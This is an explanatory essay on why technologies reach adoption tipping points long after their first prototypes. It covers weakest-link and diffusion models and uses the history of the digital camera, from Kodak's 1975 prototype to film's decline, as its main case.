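# Technological tipping points from separately developed components: the digital camera, other historical cases, and AI

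## How separately developed components reach a tipping point

Steven Sasson, an engineer at Kodak, built a digital camera in 1975. Most households bought their first one only in the 2000s.

A technological tipping point is the point after which adoption of a product rises quickly. It can come decades after the first working version, partly because most products depend on several technologies. A digital camera needs an image sensor, a processor, memory and a battery, and companies developed most of these for other uses, on schedules that had little to do with photography. Until all of them were good and cheap enough, few people bought digital cameras.

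A working device, a practical product and mass adoption are separate stages, and years can pass between them. The Roots of Progress essay *Epistemic standards for "Why did it take so long to invent X?"* reserves the word "invention" for a practical version and calls anything earlier a demo or a prototype. Its example is the aeolipile, a first-century steam turbine that could sit on a table. By one estimate the essay cites, James Watt's steam engine produced about 250,000 times as much torque. Electric light bulbs likewise existed before Edison's, but they used costly platinum filaments or burned out too soon. By this standard, Kodak's 1975 digital camera was a prototype. Below, "invention" means the first working device, because this section tries to explain the gap between that device and its wide use.

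A *component* is a technology that a product needs in order to work. A *complement* lies outside the product and makes it worth having, as a home computer did for the owner of a digital camera. Complements are easy to overlook when a change looks simple, as the switch to hybrid corn seed did. In *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, the economic historian Paul David (2003) lists what else hybrid corn required of an American farmer: chemical fertiliser and tanks to hold it, more water and perhaps a new well, a way to kill weeds, and enough working capital to buy seed again after a bad harvest.

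The *practicality threshold* is the level of performance and price at which ordinary buyers find a product worth using. The *limiting component* is the last component or complement to reach its required level, so it determines when the product crosses the threshold. By then the others are usually better or cheaper than they need to be, and that surplus is an *overhang*.

### The last component sets the date

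Suppose a product needs n components and complements, and write t1 for the date on which the first on the list becomes good and cheap enough, t2 for the next, and so on. The product becomes practical at

T = max(t1, ..., tn),

the latest of those dates. This is the weakest-link model. Getting four of five components ready ten years early does nothing to bring T forward.

The electronic computer fits the pattern fairly well. According to The Roots of Progress, nobody could have built Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design with the technology of the day. The electromechanical Harvard Mark I worked, but the all-electronic ENIAC of 1945 was more than 2,000 times as fast at multiplication. The essay identifies the vacuum tube amplifier of 1907 as the limiting component. The ENIAC came 38 years later, so T is better read as the earliest possible date than as a prediction. Once the components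 exist, somebody still has to have the idea, raise the money and make the parts work together. According to the essay, a lag of a decade or more is unsurprising after an enabling technology, as is a lag of two or three decades after an enabling scientific discovery.

In this model, someone who knows one component well will tend to forecast the product from it, and the forecast will on average be too early because the product also depends on the other components. For example, a product might need five components whose readiness dates are independent and normally distributed around the same mean, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. Each component has a one-half chance of being ready by the mean date, so the chance that all five are ready by then is 1 in 32. The expected value of the largest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is 1.163 standard deviations above the mean,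 so the expected date of the last component is about 5.8 years after the date a forecaster would get from any one of them.

The bias grows slowly with the number of components, from 2.8 years with two to 7.7 years with ten. It shrinks when the components' dates are positively correlated, as they might be if cheaper chips improved several components at once. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of dates, the bias for five components falls to about 4.1 years. It nearly disappears if one component is clearly far behind the rest and the forecaster knows which one, because the forecast can then be based on that component alone.

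It is hard to identify which component held a product back. The Roots of Progress recounts an initial assumption that the draisine, the wooden forerunner of the bicycle, needed only wood and iron tyres, both ancient technologies. A reader then pointed out that it reportedly had brass ball bearings, which were much newer and may have been essential to reduce friction. Anyone claiming that a product could have come earlier has to check every part, material and manufacturing process.

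The same arithmetic gives a sense of how large an overhang can get. In the five-component example the earliest component is ready, on average, 11.6 years before the last. If its price goes on falling by 25% a year in the meantime, it ends up at roughly a twenty-eighth of the price that the product required. A designer who finally gets the limiting component can spend that surplus at once, so the first practical version may be followed by rapid improvement. (Writers on AI use "overhang" in a related sense, mostly about computing power.)

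The weakest-link model fails where a surplus in one component can make up for a shortage in another. For example, a camera with little memory can compress its pictures more if its processor is fast enough. The way a machine is operated can also make up for a component that seems inadequate. The ENIAC had more than 17,000 vacuum tubes, and its engineers worried about failures. Some of the engineers later said that reliability was less of a problem than they had feared, particularly when they ran the tubes continuously, which avoided the stress of heating and cooling.

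The forecast changes considerably if strong components can make up for weak ones. Suppose each component's level is divided by its requirement, so that 1 means just good enough, and only the five levels multiplied together have to reach 1. A component at twice its requirement then makes up for another at half. If all five improve at the same steady percentage rate, the product becomes practical at the average of the dates when the components meet their requirements, instead of the latest, and the 5.8-year bias disappears. Most real products probably lie between these extremes. Extra memory can make up for a slower processor in some designs, but no other component can make up for a missing image sensor.

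### From a falling price to a burst of buying

The practicality threshold, treated so far as a single line, varies among buyers. A newspaper photographer who needs pictures quickly will pay more for a digital camera than a family that takes pictures on holiday. Because of this variation, a smooth fall in price produces an S-shaped adoption curve.

In a hypothetical example, a product starts at $10,000 and gets 25% cheaper every year. Each potential buyer adopts it as soon as the price drops below the most he or she will pay. These limits are lognormally distributed with a median of $300 and a standard deviation of 0.7 in natural logarithms, so about two-thirds of buyers have a limit between $150 and $600.

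| Year | Price | Share of buyers who have adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | under 0.001% |
| 3 | $4,219 | 0.008% |
| 6 | $1,780 | 0.5% |
| 9 | $751 | 9.5% |
| 12 | $317 | 47% |
| 15 | $134 | 88% |
| 18 | $56 | 99% |

Ten percent of buyers have a limit above $736, and 90% have a limit above $122. The price therefore has to fall by a factor of six for adoption to rise from 10% to 90%, which takes about 6.2 years at 25% a year. The general formula for the number of years is 2 × 1.28 × s / −ln(1 − r), where s is the standard deviation of the log limits and r is the yearly fall in price. Here that is 1.794 / 0.288.

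The price falls at the same rate throughout, which would appear as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. By year nine it has lost more than nine-tenths of its starting value, but fewer than a tenth of buyers have adopted the product. Someone watching only sales would see nearly a decade of failure and then a boom. The speed of the boom depends heavily on how fast the price falls and how widely buyers' limits vary. If the price falls by only 10% a year, adoption takes 17 years to rise from 10% to 90%. If instead buyers' limits are twice as spread out, it takes 12.5 years. The example also assumes that the limits stay fixed. If the product improves as it gets cheaper, the limits rise and adoption is faster.

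David worked out a model of this kind in the 1960s to explain why farmers in the American Midwest were slow to buy the horse-drawn mechanical reaper. The machine cost the same whatever the size of the farm, while the wages it saved grew with the acreage under grain, so there was a break-even acreage above which buying one paid. Large farms bought first. For smaller ones to follow, the machine had to become cheaper relative to the labour it replaced, and Cyrus McCormick had to improve his original design of 1834, as he did in a version he patented in 1845. In David's notation z* is the break-even acreage, F(z*) is the share of farms below it, and adoption is

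D = 1 − F(z*).

If farm sizes follow a log-logistic distribution, which resembles the lognormal, and z* falls at a constant percentage rate, D traces an exact logistic curve, the standard S-shape. He set out the general theory in *A contribution to the theory of diffusion*, a manuscript dated 1969 that a journal formally published in 2025.

In the reaper model, every farmer is fully informed, and a small farmer without a reaper is making the right choice. A cheaper machine could change that choice, but an advertising campaign would not. Most economists at the time instead attributed slow adoption to ignorance. They assumed that an innovation was better for everybody from the start and that late adopters had not yet heard about it.

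Informed buyers may also anticipate further price falls. David later added this to the model with Trond Olsen, and they found that a firm should wait to buy a machine until its yearly benefit covers the interest on its price plus the yearly fall in that price. With interest at 5% and the price falling by 25% a year, a year's use has to be worth about a third of the purchase price. If the price were steady, a twentieth would be enough. Waiting for lower prices can delay a tipping point by years, although in the worked example it would shift the whole curve later and leave the 6.2 years between 10% and 90% unchanged.

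### When adopters bring in further adopters

Adoption can also tip with no threshold in price at all, if each adopter makes the next one more likely. The best-known version comes from Frank Bass, who proposed in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) that the timing of a first purchase depends on how many people have already bought. Tested on eleven consumer durables, his model gave good predictions of the size and the date of the sales peak. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, a survey of the work that followed, write it as

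dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF),

where F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted. The coefficient p stands for people who adopt on their own initiative, and q for imitation. At launch, when F is zero, the chance that someone who has not yet adopted does so within a short period is set by p alone. As F grows the imitation term grows with it, and sales rise until there are too few people left to persuade. The peak comes at (ln q − ln p)/(p + q).

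*A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications from 15 articles. Later writers take average values of p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year from it. With those values, a non-adopter's rate of adoption rises from 3% a year at launch to 22% once half the market has bought. Sales peak a little over six years after launch, and adoption goes from 10% to 90% in about 9.5 years. The curve looks much like the one in the table above, although the model doesn't include price or product improvement.

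*Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) found that the time between the development of consumer durables and their launch was long, and that the longer it was, the lower p was and the longer sales took to peak. This is evidence against the idea that a long wait stores up a sudden boom, though overhang may still matter for some products.

Feedback can also work through the product itself. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur studied increasing returns to adoption, where a technology becomes more valuable as more people use it because makers learn from experience or users benefit from one another. Suppose half of all buyers prefer technology A by 10 units of benefit, the other half prefer B by 10, and every purchase adds 1 unit to that technology's value for later buyers. Buyers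 arrive in random order, and they follow their own preferences while the two technologies have similar numbers of purchases. Once A is more than 10 purchases ahead, even buyers who prefer B choose A, and nobody buys B again. The random order of arrival therefore determines which technology wins. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), adds that the winner need not be the more efficient technology and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not dislodge it.

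Arthur's model is more about which technology wins than when, because every buyer in it must choose one on arrival and cannot wait. *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, by Cabral, addresses timing by adding network effects to a threshold model with a falling cost. Part of each adopter's benefit is fixed, and part grows with the number of other adopters. When the network part is small, adoption rises smoothly as the cost falls. When it exceeds a critical size, both low and high adoption are stable over a range of costs, and at the bottom of that range a tiny further fall in cost makes adoption jump from low to high. In Cabral's worked example, adoption rises smoothly if the network provides a quarter of the benefit at full adoption, and jumps if it provides half. Jumps are also more likely when buyers are similar. In practice, people take time to notice what others have done, so Cabral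 expects a steep S-curve rather than a literal jump.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

If falling prices are attracting new buyers, a forecaster can watch the price, which may give years of warning. If existing adopters are bringing in new ones, the price may show nothing unusual right up to the boom. The adoption curve alone seldom shows which is happening. Kandler and Steele, in *Innovation Diffusion in Time and Space*, show that its usual shape is consistent with either social learning or differing thresholds, and David makes much the same point about logistic curves.

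The detailed shape of an adoption curve can still rule out some explanations. Young (2016), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, analyses contagion models, in which people adopt on contact with earlier adopters or with an outside source such as advertising. Individuals in these models can differ in almost any way, but adoption cannot speed up once half the population has adopted. A more sensitive test divides the rate of new adoption by the product of the shares of adopters and non-adopters. Under this kind of contagion, that ratio must fall throughout. In the lognormal price example above, it falls until half the buyers have adopted and then rises, from about 0.66 at 50% adoption to 0.80 at 90%, which this kind of contagion cannot produce.

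Little can be concluded from that, because the climb results from choosing a lognormal distribution. With David's log-logistic distribution the ratio is flat, and in a contagion model with very little outside influence it is so nearly flat that no one could distinguish the two from real sales figures. Young points out that a price-driven curve has no characteristic shape, because it depends on both the path of prices and the spread of buyers' limits.

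Data on individuals are more useful. Heiman, McWilliams and Zilberman (2022), in *Adoption of Innovations*, note that imitation models work well with aggregate figures, while the threshold model can use data on particular people or firms, either over time or at one moment. Researchers can use such data to test whether early adopters were those with the most to gain, such as the farmers with the most acreage, or those who knew other adopters. Cabral suggests measuring how much each adopter uses the product. Under a pure threshold mechanism, heavy users buy first, so average use falls as lighter users join. If word of mouth spreads the product at random, average use stays level. When the benefit comes entirely from the network, average use rises steadily in the word-of-mouth case, but rises and then falls in the threshold case.

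He tried this on American fax machines from the mid-1960s to 1990. The number in use rose sharply around 1987, and pages per machine rose at first and then declined, which is what a threshold model with strong network effects would produce. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the series is short and offices often shared a machine. As machines became cheaper, fewer people probably shared each one, so pages per machine could fall while pages per person kept rising. That would fit word of mouth just as well.

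If the price stopped falling for a few years, it would be easier to tell the two mechanisms apart. New adoption would continue under contagion, but under a pure threshold mechanism it would stop once everyone willing to pay that price had bought. However, the price may itself depend on adoption. In David and Olsen's model, manufacturers learn from each machine they produce, so earlier sales are partly responsible for the lower price that later buyers pay.

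## The 1975 Kodak camera and the components it lacked

Steven Sasson built his camera in about a year, mostly from parts that companies had developed for other products. In late 1974 his supervisor, Gareth Lloyd, had asked him to investigate a new type of image sensor from Fairchild Semiconductor. Sasson's *We Had No Idea* describes the rest of the hardware: a lens from a bin of used parts at Kodak's Super 8 movie camera production line, a circuit from a digital voltmeter design to turn the sensor's output into numbers, a portable cassette recorder made for storing data from instruments, and sixteen AA nickel-cadmium batteries. The camera weighed 3.6 kilograms and was about the size of a toaster, according to the historian Marsh in *How the Digital Camera Transformed Our Concept of History*.

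The Cyclops, a hobbyist camera with 32 × 32 pixels, may have come slightly earlier than Kodak's. It had no storage of its own, according to Amateur Photographer's *The story of the world's first digital camera*.

### How the prototype took a picture

The sensor was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a silicon chip with a grid of tiny electrodes on its surface. Light striking the silicon frees electric charge. A voltage on each electrode creates a "potential well" beneath it, which traps nearby charge in proportion to the light that fell there. Circuits then change the voltages in sequence, moving the packets of charge from well to well until they reach an output one at a time. Each packet produces an electrical pulse whose height is proportional to the brightness of one small area of the picture. Fairchild's chip had 100 × 100 light-sensitive sites, so a picture consisted of 10,000 pulses.

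The converter turned each pulse into a 4-bit number, which allowed 16 shades of grey. The chip delivered a whole picture in 50 milliseconds, but the cassette recorder needed 23 seconds to record it, about 460 times as long. The picture could not stay in the sensor for that time because heat, like light, frees charge in silicon, and this "dark current" slowly fills the wells even when no light reaches them. In their 1978 patent, *Electronic still camera*, Lloyd and Sasson criticise an earlier design that sent the picture straight from sensor to recorder in about a second, which was still long enough for dark current to damage it. The damage was uneven because the last wells to empty had been filling for longest.

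They solved this by putting fast memory between the sensor and the tape. The Digital Camera Museum's *Kodak Prototype (1975)* quotes Sasson as saying that he used twelve chips of 4,096 bits each. A picture of 10,000 pixels at 4 bits each takes 40,000 bits. Twelve chips hold 49,152 bits, but ten would have been enough, with 40,960. He probably used twelve because of how such chips work. If each supplies one bit at a time, storing one bit for every pixel takes three chips, so storing all 4 bits takes twelve.

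To see a picture, Sasson moved the cassette to a separate playback unit, built around a microprocessor development system that cost several thousand dollars. The unit expanded the image from 100 lines to 400 and produced a signal for an ordinary television. The first portrait, in December 1975, was of a technician named Joy Marshall. Her dark hair and the white background came out well, but her face showed only static. Sasson had reversed the order of the bits, which makes no difference to pure black (0000) or pure white (1111) but scrambles most of the greys in between. He swapped some wires to correct the order, and her face appeared.

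### A forecast from one component

Throughout 1976 Sasson demonstrated the camera to groups of Kodak managers by photographing people in the room and showing them the pictures on a television. They asked why anyone would want to look at pictures that way, how people would store them, what an electronic photo album would look like, and when consumers could have such a camera. All but the last question were about complements, and Sasson writes that he had no idea how to answer them.

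Sasson estimated that digital cameras would take 15 to 20 years to match consumer film. In PetaPixel's *How Steve Sasson Invented the Digital Camera*, he recalls asking Kodak's research laboratories how many pixels would match a photograph on 110 film, the worst consumer format he could think of. They told him a million, or 2 million for colour. His camera had 10,000. He based his estimate on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

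A reconstruction of the calculation starts with the increase from 10,000 pixels to 2 million, which is a factor of 200, or about 7.6 doublings. That takes 15 years at two years per doubling and 19 years at two and a half, so counting from 1976, the camera would arrive between 1991 and 1995. The date depends heavily on the doubling time. Gordon Moore's original 1965 estimate of one year would have put it in 1984, and a doubling time of three years would have put it in 1999.

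Consumer digital cameras went on sale in 1994 and 1995, in line with the forecast. Sasson told PetaPixel that it was not a bad prediction but was right "for all the wrong reasons", and in another interview, MegaPixel's *Steven Sasson*, he calls its accuracy "largely luck".

He made two errors that roughly cancelled out: he expected pixel counts to grow faster than they did, and he overestimated how many pixels buyers would require. By his account, consumer cameras reached 2 million pixels around 1999, 23 years after the demonstrations, with models such as the Kodak DC280. That implies a doubling about every three years. But the cameras that opened the consumer market had about 300,000 pixels, a sixth or less of his requirement. Many of their owners wanted pictures for a computer screen, and 300,000 pixels filled a typical screen of the time.

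Sensors had improved faster than Sasson assumed. Kodak produced its first megapixel sensor in 1986, a hundredfold increase over Fairchild's chip in 11 years, or a doubling every 1.7 years. But his calculation covered only the number of pixels, not what they would cost or whether the rest of the camera would improve as quickly. A forecast from one component tends to be too early, and Sasson's was four to eight years early by his own standard of 2 million affordable pixels.

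Some of the other components, such as memory, would have kept pace because Moore's law applies to them too. A 2-million-pixel picture at 4 bits per pixel would have filled nearly 2,000 of Sasson's memory chips, but a 200-fold improvement brings the number down to about ten. Moore's law does not apply to cassette tape, and at the prototype's recording speed, the same picture would have taken 77 minutes to store. It also does not apply to batteries, lenses, or whether people own something to view their pictures on. The Associated Press' *Digital, delayed* reports that Sasson never imagined the internet, personal computers or home printers.

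Kodak patented the camera but did not put it into production. According to Snopes' *Eastman Kodak invented first digital camera*, this was largely because the device was not ready for the market, and the numbers above support that explanation.

### Where the missing components came from

Willard Boyle and George Smith conceived the CCD at Bell Labs in 1969. Sasson believes the early chips were eventually meant to replace the Vidicon, the vacuum tube inside television cameras. Astronomers used them first, because the pixels stayed exactly in place and an observatory could cool the chip to reduce noise. The early chips recorded only black and white. Colour required a mosaic of tiny filters over the pixels, which Kodak's 1986 sensor had.

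Manufacturers then designed consumer sensors for video. A television picture needs only about 300,000 pixels, so camcorder makers had little reason to pay for more. This probably explains why resolution barely rose between Sony's experimental still camera of 1981, which had about 280,000 pixels, and Apple's first consumer model 13 years later, which had 307,000. The video market made sensors of that size cheap but did little to lower the price of larger ones.

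Camera makers took longer to settle on a storage medium. Ohkawa, an engineer who developed digital cameras at Toshiba, says in the history *Systematic Survey on Digital Still Cameras* that around 1981 the company also built a prototype that recorded digital pictures on audio cassettes, and that playback was too slow for practical use. *Electronic still camera utilizing image compression and digital storage*, a later patent, discusses small floppy disks, bubble memory and credit-card-sized memory cards as possible media. Cameras eventually used flash memory, a chip that keeps its contents without power. Fujio Masuoka and colleagues at Toshiba developed it in the 1980s as a general replacement for more expensive memory chips and magnetic storage. According to Ohkawa, a digital camera that used semiconductor storage appeared in the late 1980s, but it cost more than 1 million yen and its pictures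 were only good enough for a television.

Compression reduced the memory a camera needed. The JPEG method, which became an international standard in 1992, divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then stores the fine patterns less precisely, because people barely notice the loss. A committee from telecommunications and standards bodies developed it for sending and storing photographs of every kind.

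The effect is easiest to see at Casio, a maker of watches and calculators. *Casio QV-10* (Aoshima and Fukushima, 1997) traces the company's attempts to make a camera in detail. Between 1988 and 1992, Casio's engineers built a digital prototype called the DC-90, which had no compression and a memory board with 256 chips totalling 12 megabytes. The QV-10, which went on sale in 1995, used JPEG compression and held 96 pictures in 2 megabytes, about 22 kilobytes each. Compression takes a lot of calculation, so processing power was partly making up for scarce memory.

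Processors had to use less power as well as run faster. The DC-90 used general-purpose programmable logic chips and ran so hot that the engineers nicknamed it "Atsuko", or Hot Child. They had to put a cooling fan in the space meant for the viewfinder, so they attached a small liquid-crystal television on top to see what they were photographing. This led to the idea of a camera with a built-in screen. They used a Hitachi processor in the QV-10, after trying one in a small camera that put faces on stickers for a label printer.

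The screen came from a struggling business at Casio, which had spent 20 billion yen on a factory for liquid-crystal panels, largely for pocket televisions. The televisions sold poorly because reception was bad in many places. Hitoshi Nakayama, a planner at the company, suggested that owners who couldn't watch broadcasts could use the television to view pictures they had taken. He had twice proposed an electronic camera without getting approval. In December 1992 he proposed a television with a camera in it, and the president approved. The first sample, a year later, still had a television tuner.

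Batteries improved less than the other parts. Makers of camcorders, laptops and mobile phones created most of the demand for better rechargeable cells, including lithium-ion ones, which Sony began selling in 1991. The QV-10 still ran on ordinary AA cells, though it needed only four where Sasson's camera had needed sixteen. This reduction probably came more from efficient electronics than from better batteries. Screens continued to use a lot of power for years. Nikon's *The COOLPIX 900*, about a camera from 1998, explains that the designers kept an optical viewfinder partly so that owners could leave the screen off, and chose AA cells because they were on sale everywhere.

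Home computers hardly existed when Sasson gave his demonstrations. The DC-90 could connect to a computer, but personal computers then had difficulty displaying clear colour pictures. By the mid-1990s computers had improved, many more people owned them, and they could send pictures to one another over the internet. The spread of computers also made better sensors more valuable. According to Ohkawa, designing for computers freed camera makers from the limits of the television screen, which made higher resolution worth having.

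In 1995, consumer digital cameras still had too few pixels to replace film for prints, even with an excellent home printer. IEEE Spectrum's *Kodak KAF-1300 Image Sensor* says that 1.3 million pixels were enough for a sharp print of 5 by 7 inches. At the same number of pixels per inch, a picture 640 pixels wide makes a print about 3.5 inches across.

### What each early camera still lacked

| Camera | Pixels | Storage | Viewing | Price |
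|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kodak prototype, 1975 | 10,000 | Cassette tape | Television with playback unit | Not for sale |
| Sony Mavica, 1981 | 280,000 | Analogue floppy disk | Television with viewer | About 1,500 marks (planned) |
| Kodak DCS, 1991 | 1.3 million | 200 MB hard disk in separate unit | Monochrome screen on the unit | $20,000–25,000 |
| Apple QuickTake 100, 1994 | 307,000 | Memory for 8 pictures at full resolution | Computer | Under $1,000 |
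| Casio QV-10, 1995 | About 250,000 | Flash memory for 96 pictures | Built-in colour screen or computer | 65,000 yen |

Sony avoided the problem of digital storage in the Mavica by recording the sensor's analogue video signal directly on a small magnetic disk, which required no converter or memory chips. TekkiePix's *Mavica* gives the disk's speed as 3,600 revolutions a minute. One turn therefore lasted a sixtieth of a second, the time an American or Japanese television took to draw half the lines of a picture. Analogue recording lost some of the signal, and the pictures were only as sharp as a television's. Sony planned to sell the camera within two years, according to the Swiss Camera Museum's *1981 A photograph in "still video*, but the 1981 model never reached the market.

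Casio released a camera of this kind, the VS-101, in January 1987. It had a 300,000-pixel sensor and cost about 100,000 yen. The company hoped to sell 10,000 a month but sold between 3,000 and 4,000 in total. Hiroyuki Suetaka, who led the project, concluded that analogue technology was too immature and spent the next five years on digital prototypes that Casio did not sell as cameras. The failure made the phrase "electronic camera" nearly taboo among Casio's senior managers, which is one reason Nakayama later had to call his proposal a television.

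Ten years after Sony's announcement, the Kodak DCS had a sensor good enough for newspaper work, but its storage was awkward. It developed from a camera Kodak had built for discreet government use. McGarvey, in *The World's First DSLR Cameras*, recalls that he and his colleagues hid most of that camera's electronics in a shoulder bag. The commercial version put the sensor in a Nikon film camera and connected it by cable to a 5-kilogram storage unit. epi-centre's *Photography needs more sex*, an early report by a photographer who had tried the prototype, says that the 200-megabyte disk held about 150 pictures, or 600 with compression. The uncompressed figure roughly matches one byte per pixel. The DCS cost up to $25,000 and had 987 buyers in its first few years.

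The storage problem soon eased because disk makers had developed 2.5-inch hard drives for portable computers. In 1992 Kodak put one inside the back of its next model, the DCS 200. The Digital Camera Museum's *Kodak DCS 200 (1992)* says that Kodak could build the storage into the camera only because these small drives had just appeared. To save money, Kodak used the cheapest Nikon body with a removable back. It also dropped the screen. The camera still suited only publishers and professionals.

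The QuickTake 100, which Kodak manufactured for Apple, reached consumers by giving up most of those pixels. It was the first digital camera under $1,000. At full resolution it held eight pictures, a third of a 24-exposure roll of film, and it had no screen for reviewing them.

The QV-10 had a screen and room for several rolls' worth of pictures. Camera Legend's *The Casio QV-10* (2016) describes a 1.8-inch display with 61,380 pixels, where owners could check a picture immediately and delete it if they didn't like it. The camera weighed 190 grams, and shops soon sold it for less than 50,000 yen. Casio had planned to make 3,000 a month and was aiming for 30,000 by the end of the year.

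Aoshima and Fukushima report that observers generally credited this success to the screen, the price and the growing number of people with a computer. Sasson had based his forecast on pixel count, which was not among these reasons. Sensors had been good enough for pictures on a screen since about 1981, but the lack of cheap memory, compression and home computers had held the product back. Sensors were still inadequate for family prints in 1995, and affordable cameras did not reach Sasson's 2 million pixels for another four years.

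## How digital cameras replaced film and then lost to phones

By 1999 consumers could buy a 2-megapixel digital camera for about $1,000. A columnist who bought one reports in Microprocessor Report's *Coming of Age* (1999) that he also paid about $250 for a memory card with room for 160 pictures and $80 for a card reader, and that the whole package came to about $1,400. A $200 film camera took better pictures, though each roll cost $10 to $15 to buy, process and print.

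The $1,200 difference would have paid for 80 to 120 rolls. *How much longer can photographic film hold on?* (Dobbin, 2011) reports that Americans bought 786 million rolls in 2000, or about seven and a half per household. At that rate, an average household would have needed 11 to 16 years to recover the difference. David's farmers faced the same calculation with the reaper, but with acres of grain instead of rolls of film.

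The columnist expected consumer digital photography to take off in a few years, once the $1,000 cameras cost perhaps $250. For a 2-megapixel camera, that is about $130 per megapixel. Reviewed (2005) gives the average American price as $119 per megapixel in 2003 and $82 in 2004, a 31% drop. According to Digital Imaging Reporter's *Print Behavior Continues to Change; Digicams Sales Holding Steady* (2007), Americans first bought more digital cameras than film cameras in 2003. The columnist's price estimate was therefore fairly accurate, although price was not the only thing that changed in those years.

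### How long the change took

The worldwide figures below are shipments by members of the Camera & Imaging Products Association (CIPA), a Japanese trade group, as reported in Statista's *Market share of leading digital camera manufacturers worldwide*, PetaPixel's *Camera Shipments Increased for Consecutive Years for the First Time* (2026) and Capture's *The photography resurgence is real*. The exception is the 1999 figure, which the market research firm IDC projected during that year. The American figures come from the Photo Marketing Association, a trade body, as reported by Digital Imaging Reporter, Reviewed, Dobbin and TWICE (2008).

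| Measure | Figures | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|
| Digital cameras shipped worldwide | 4.7 million (1999), 121 million (2010), 7.9 million (2023), 9.4 million (2025) | 26-fold rise in 11 years, then a 94% fall in 13 |
| US camera sales, digital and film | 9 and 14.2 million (2002), 23 and 2 million (2007, projected) | 10% to 90% digital in 7.6 years |
| Pictures taken, digital and film | 12.9 and 13.9 billion (2004), 26.2 and 6.8 billion (2007, projected) | 10% to 90% digital in 9.3 years |
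| US households with a digital camera | 41% (2004), 57% (2006), 66% (2007) | 10% to 90% in 12.8 years |
| US film camera sales | 19.7 million (2000), 280,000 (2009) | Halved every 18 months |
| US sales of film rolls | 786 million (2000), 20 million (2011, expected) | Halved every 2.1 years |

The times from 10% to 90% are rough because they assume a logistic curve through the first and last figures in each row. The household estimate also assumes that every household would eventually have bought a digital camera. If only 80% would have, the time falls to 8.7 years. The estimate of 7.6 years for camera sales could be too short, because the trade association also reported that 80% of the new cameras sold in the year to May 2007 were digital. Using that figure would raise the estimate to about ten years.

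Digital cameras did not spread especially fast. They took close to the 9.5 years that the Bass model gives with average values, and they replaced film in stages. In the United States they led in camera sales by 2003, but they accounted for slightly less than half of the pictures taken in 2004. Prints changed later still, and *digital cameras are mainstream* (2005) gives a forecast that only 28% of that year's prints would be digital.

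Film camera sales fell faster than film sales because people who bought a digital camera immediately stopped buying film cameras, while others kept using film in the cameras they already owned.

The decline of film companies was more sudden than the development of the digital camera. Americans bought more than 800 million rolls of film in 1999, nearly 25 years after Kodak's prototype. Combined sales of rolls and single-use cameras peaked the next year, and sales of rolls then fell by an average of 28% a year until 2011. A film manufacturer watching only its own sales would have had almost no warning of this decline.

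### Did home computers cause the take-off?

In *Factors affecting the take-off of innovative technologies*, Wei and Xiao (2012) investigated why American sales of digital cameras took off between 2001 and 2004. They used a statistical model of film and digital camera shipments to compare possible causes. They attributed the decline of film cameras mainly to growth in household computer ownership and in the market share of Windows XP, which Microsoft released in late 2001, and found that computer ownership was the most important factor in the spread of digital cameras.

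They also found that digital cameras mostly replaced cheap film compacts, and were much less likely to replace the film single-lens reflex (SLR) cameras that serious photographers preferred. Early digital cameras had lower resolution than film SLRs and could not produce some of their optical effects. Serious photographers also tended to own both a film SLR and a digital camera. Digital SLRs made up only 4% of digital camera sales in the period.

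Computers plausibly mattered because people needed a way to get pictures out of their digital cameras. In February 2002 the Lawrence Journal-World listed five ways to do this, including a cable, a card reader and a trip to the camera store. Film users dropped off a roll and collected their prints an hour later. Windows XP made digital transfers easier by supporting a standard way for cameras and computers to exchange pictures. In 2004, people made 61% of their digital prints at home.

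The study is weaker evidence that computer ownership caused the take-off. Over those four years, computer ownership rose, cameras improved and their prices fell, all more or less steadily. The share of Windows XP began at zero and could only go up, so it would have correlated with almost anything that was growing. Four years of data contain at most 48 monthly observations, which makes it hard to separate the effects of these trends.

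Wei and Xiao cite three-stage least squares, a method for estimating several linked equations together. Such a method can account for film and digital sales affecting each other, but it cannot by itself rule out a common trend behind cameras and computers. Causation may also have run from cameras to computers. The Microprocessor Report columnist thought that switching to digital photography made a home computer, and its speed, far more important to its owner.

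The size of the effect is also puzzling. More than half of American households already had a computer in 2001, so the number acquiring their first one each year was modest. Digital camera sales doubled from 9 million in 2002 to 18.2 million in 2004, and first-time computer owners can't have bought most of those cameras. If computer ownership had the largest effect, it was probably a proxy for related changes, such as faster machines, better software and friends who could receive pictures by email. A better test would compare households that bought computers at different times but faced the same camera prices.

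Later figures suggest that home computers mattered less as more people bought digital cameras. Between 2004 and the first half of 2007, the share of digital prints made at home fell from 61% to 38.7%, while the share made in shops rose from 31% to 47.8%. Many shops had installed kiosks where customers could print straight from a memory card. Household ownership of digital cameras rose by 25 percentage points over roughly the same period. Not having a home computer probably kept some people from buying a digital camera early on, but kiosks could partly replace the computer for later buyers.

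### Forecasts that were too early and too late

The 1999 column also reported IDC's forecast that digital camera sales would reach 22 million in 2003. Actual sales were about twice that. Brainstorm's *Photo finished* (2004) gives 41 million, and Daily Research News Online's *Europe Leads Digital Camera Boom* (2005) reports an estimate for 2004 that implies up to 47 million in 2003. Goldstein's *Boom Times for Western European Digital Camera Market* (2004) reports a later IDC count of almost 16 million for Western Europe alone.

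IDC's forecast implied growth of 47% a year, but sales grew by at least 72% a year. At the growth rate IDC expected, sales would have reached 41 million only about a year and a half later than they did. Many others in the industry were even further off. According to Digital Imaging Reporter, they predicted in the late 1990s that digital cameras would need 15 to 20 years to become mainstream and begin to replace film. In the United States, digital cameras overtook film cameras in five or six years.

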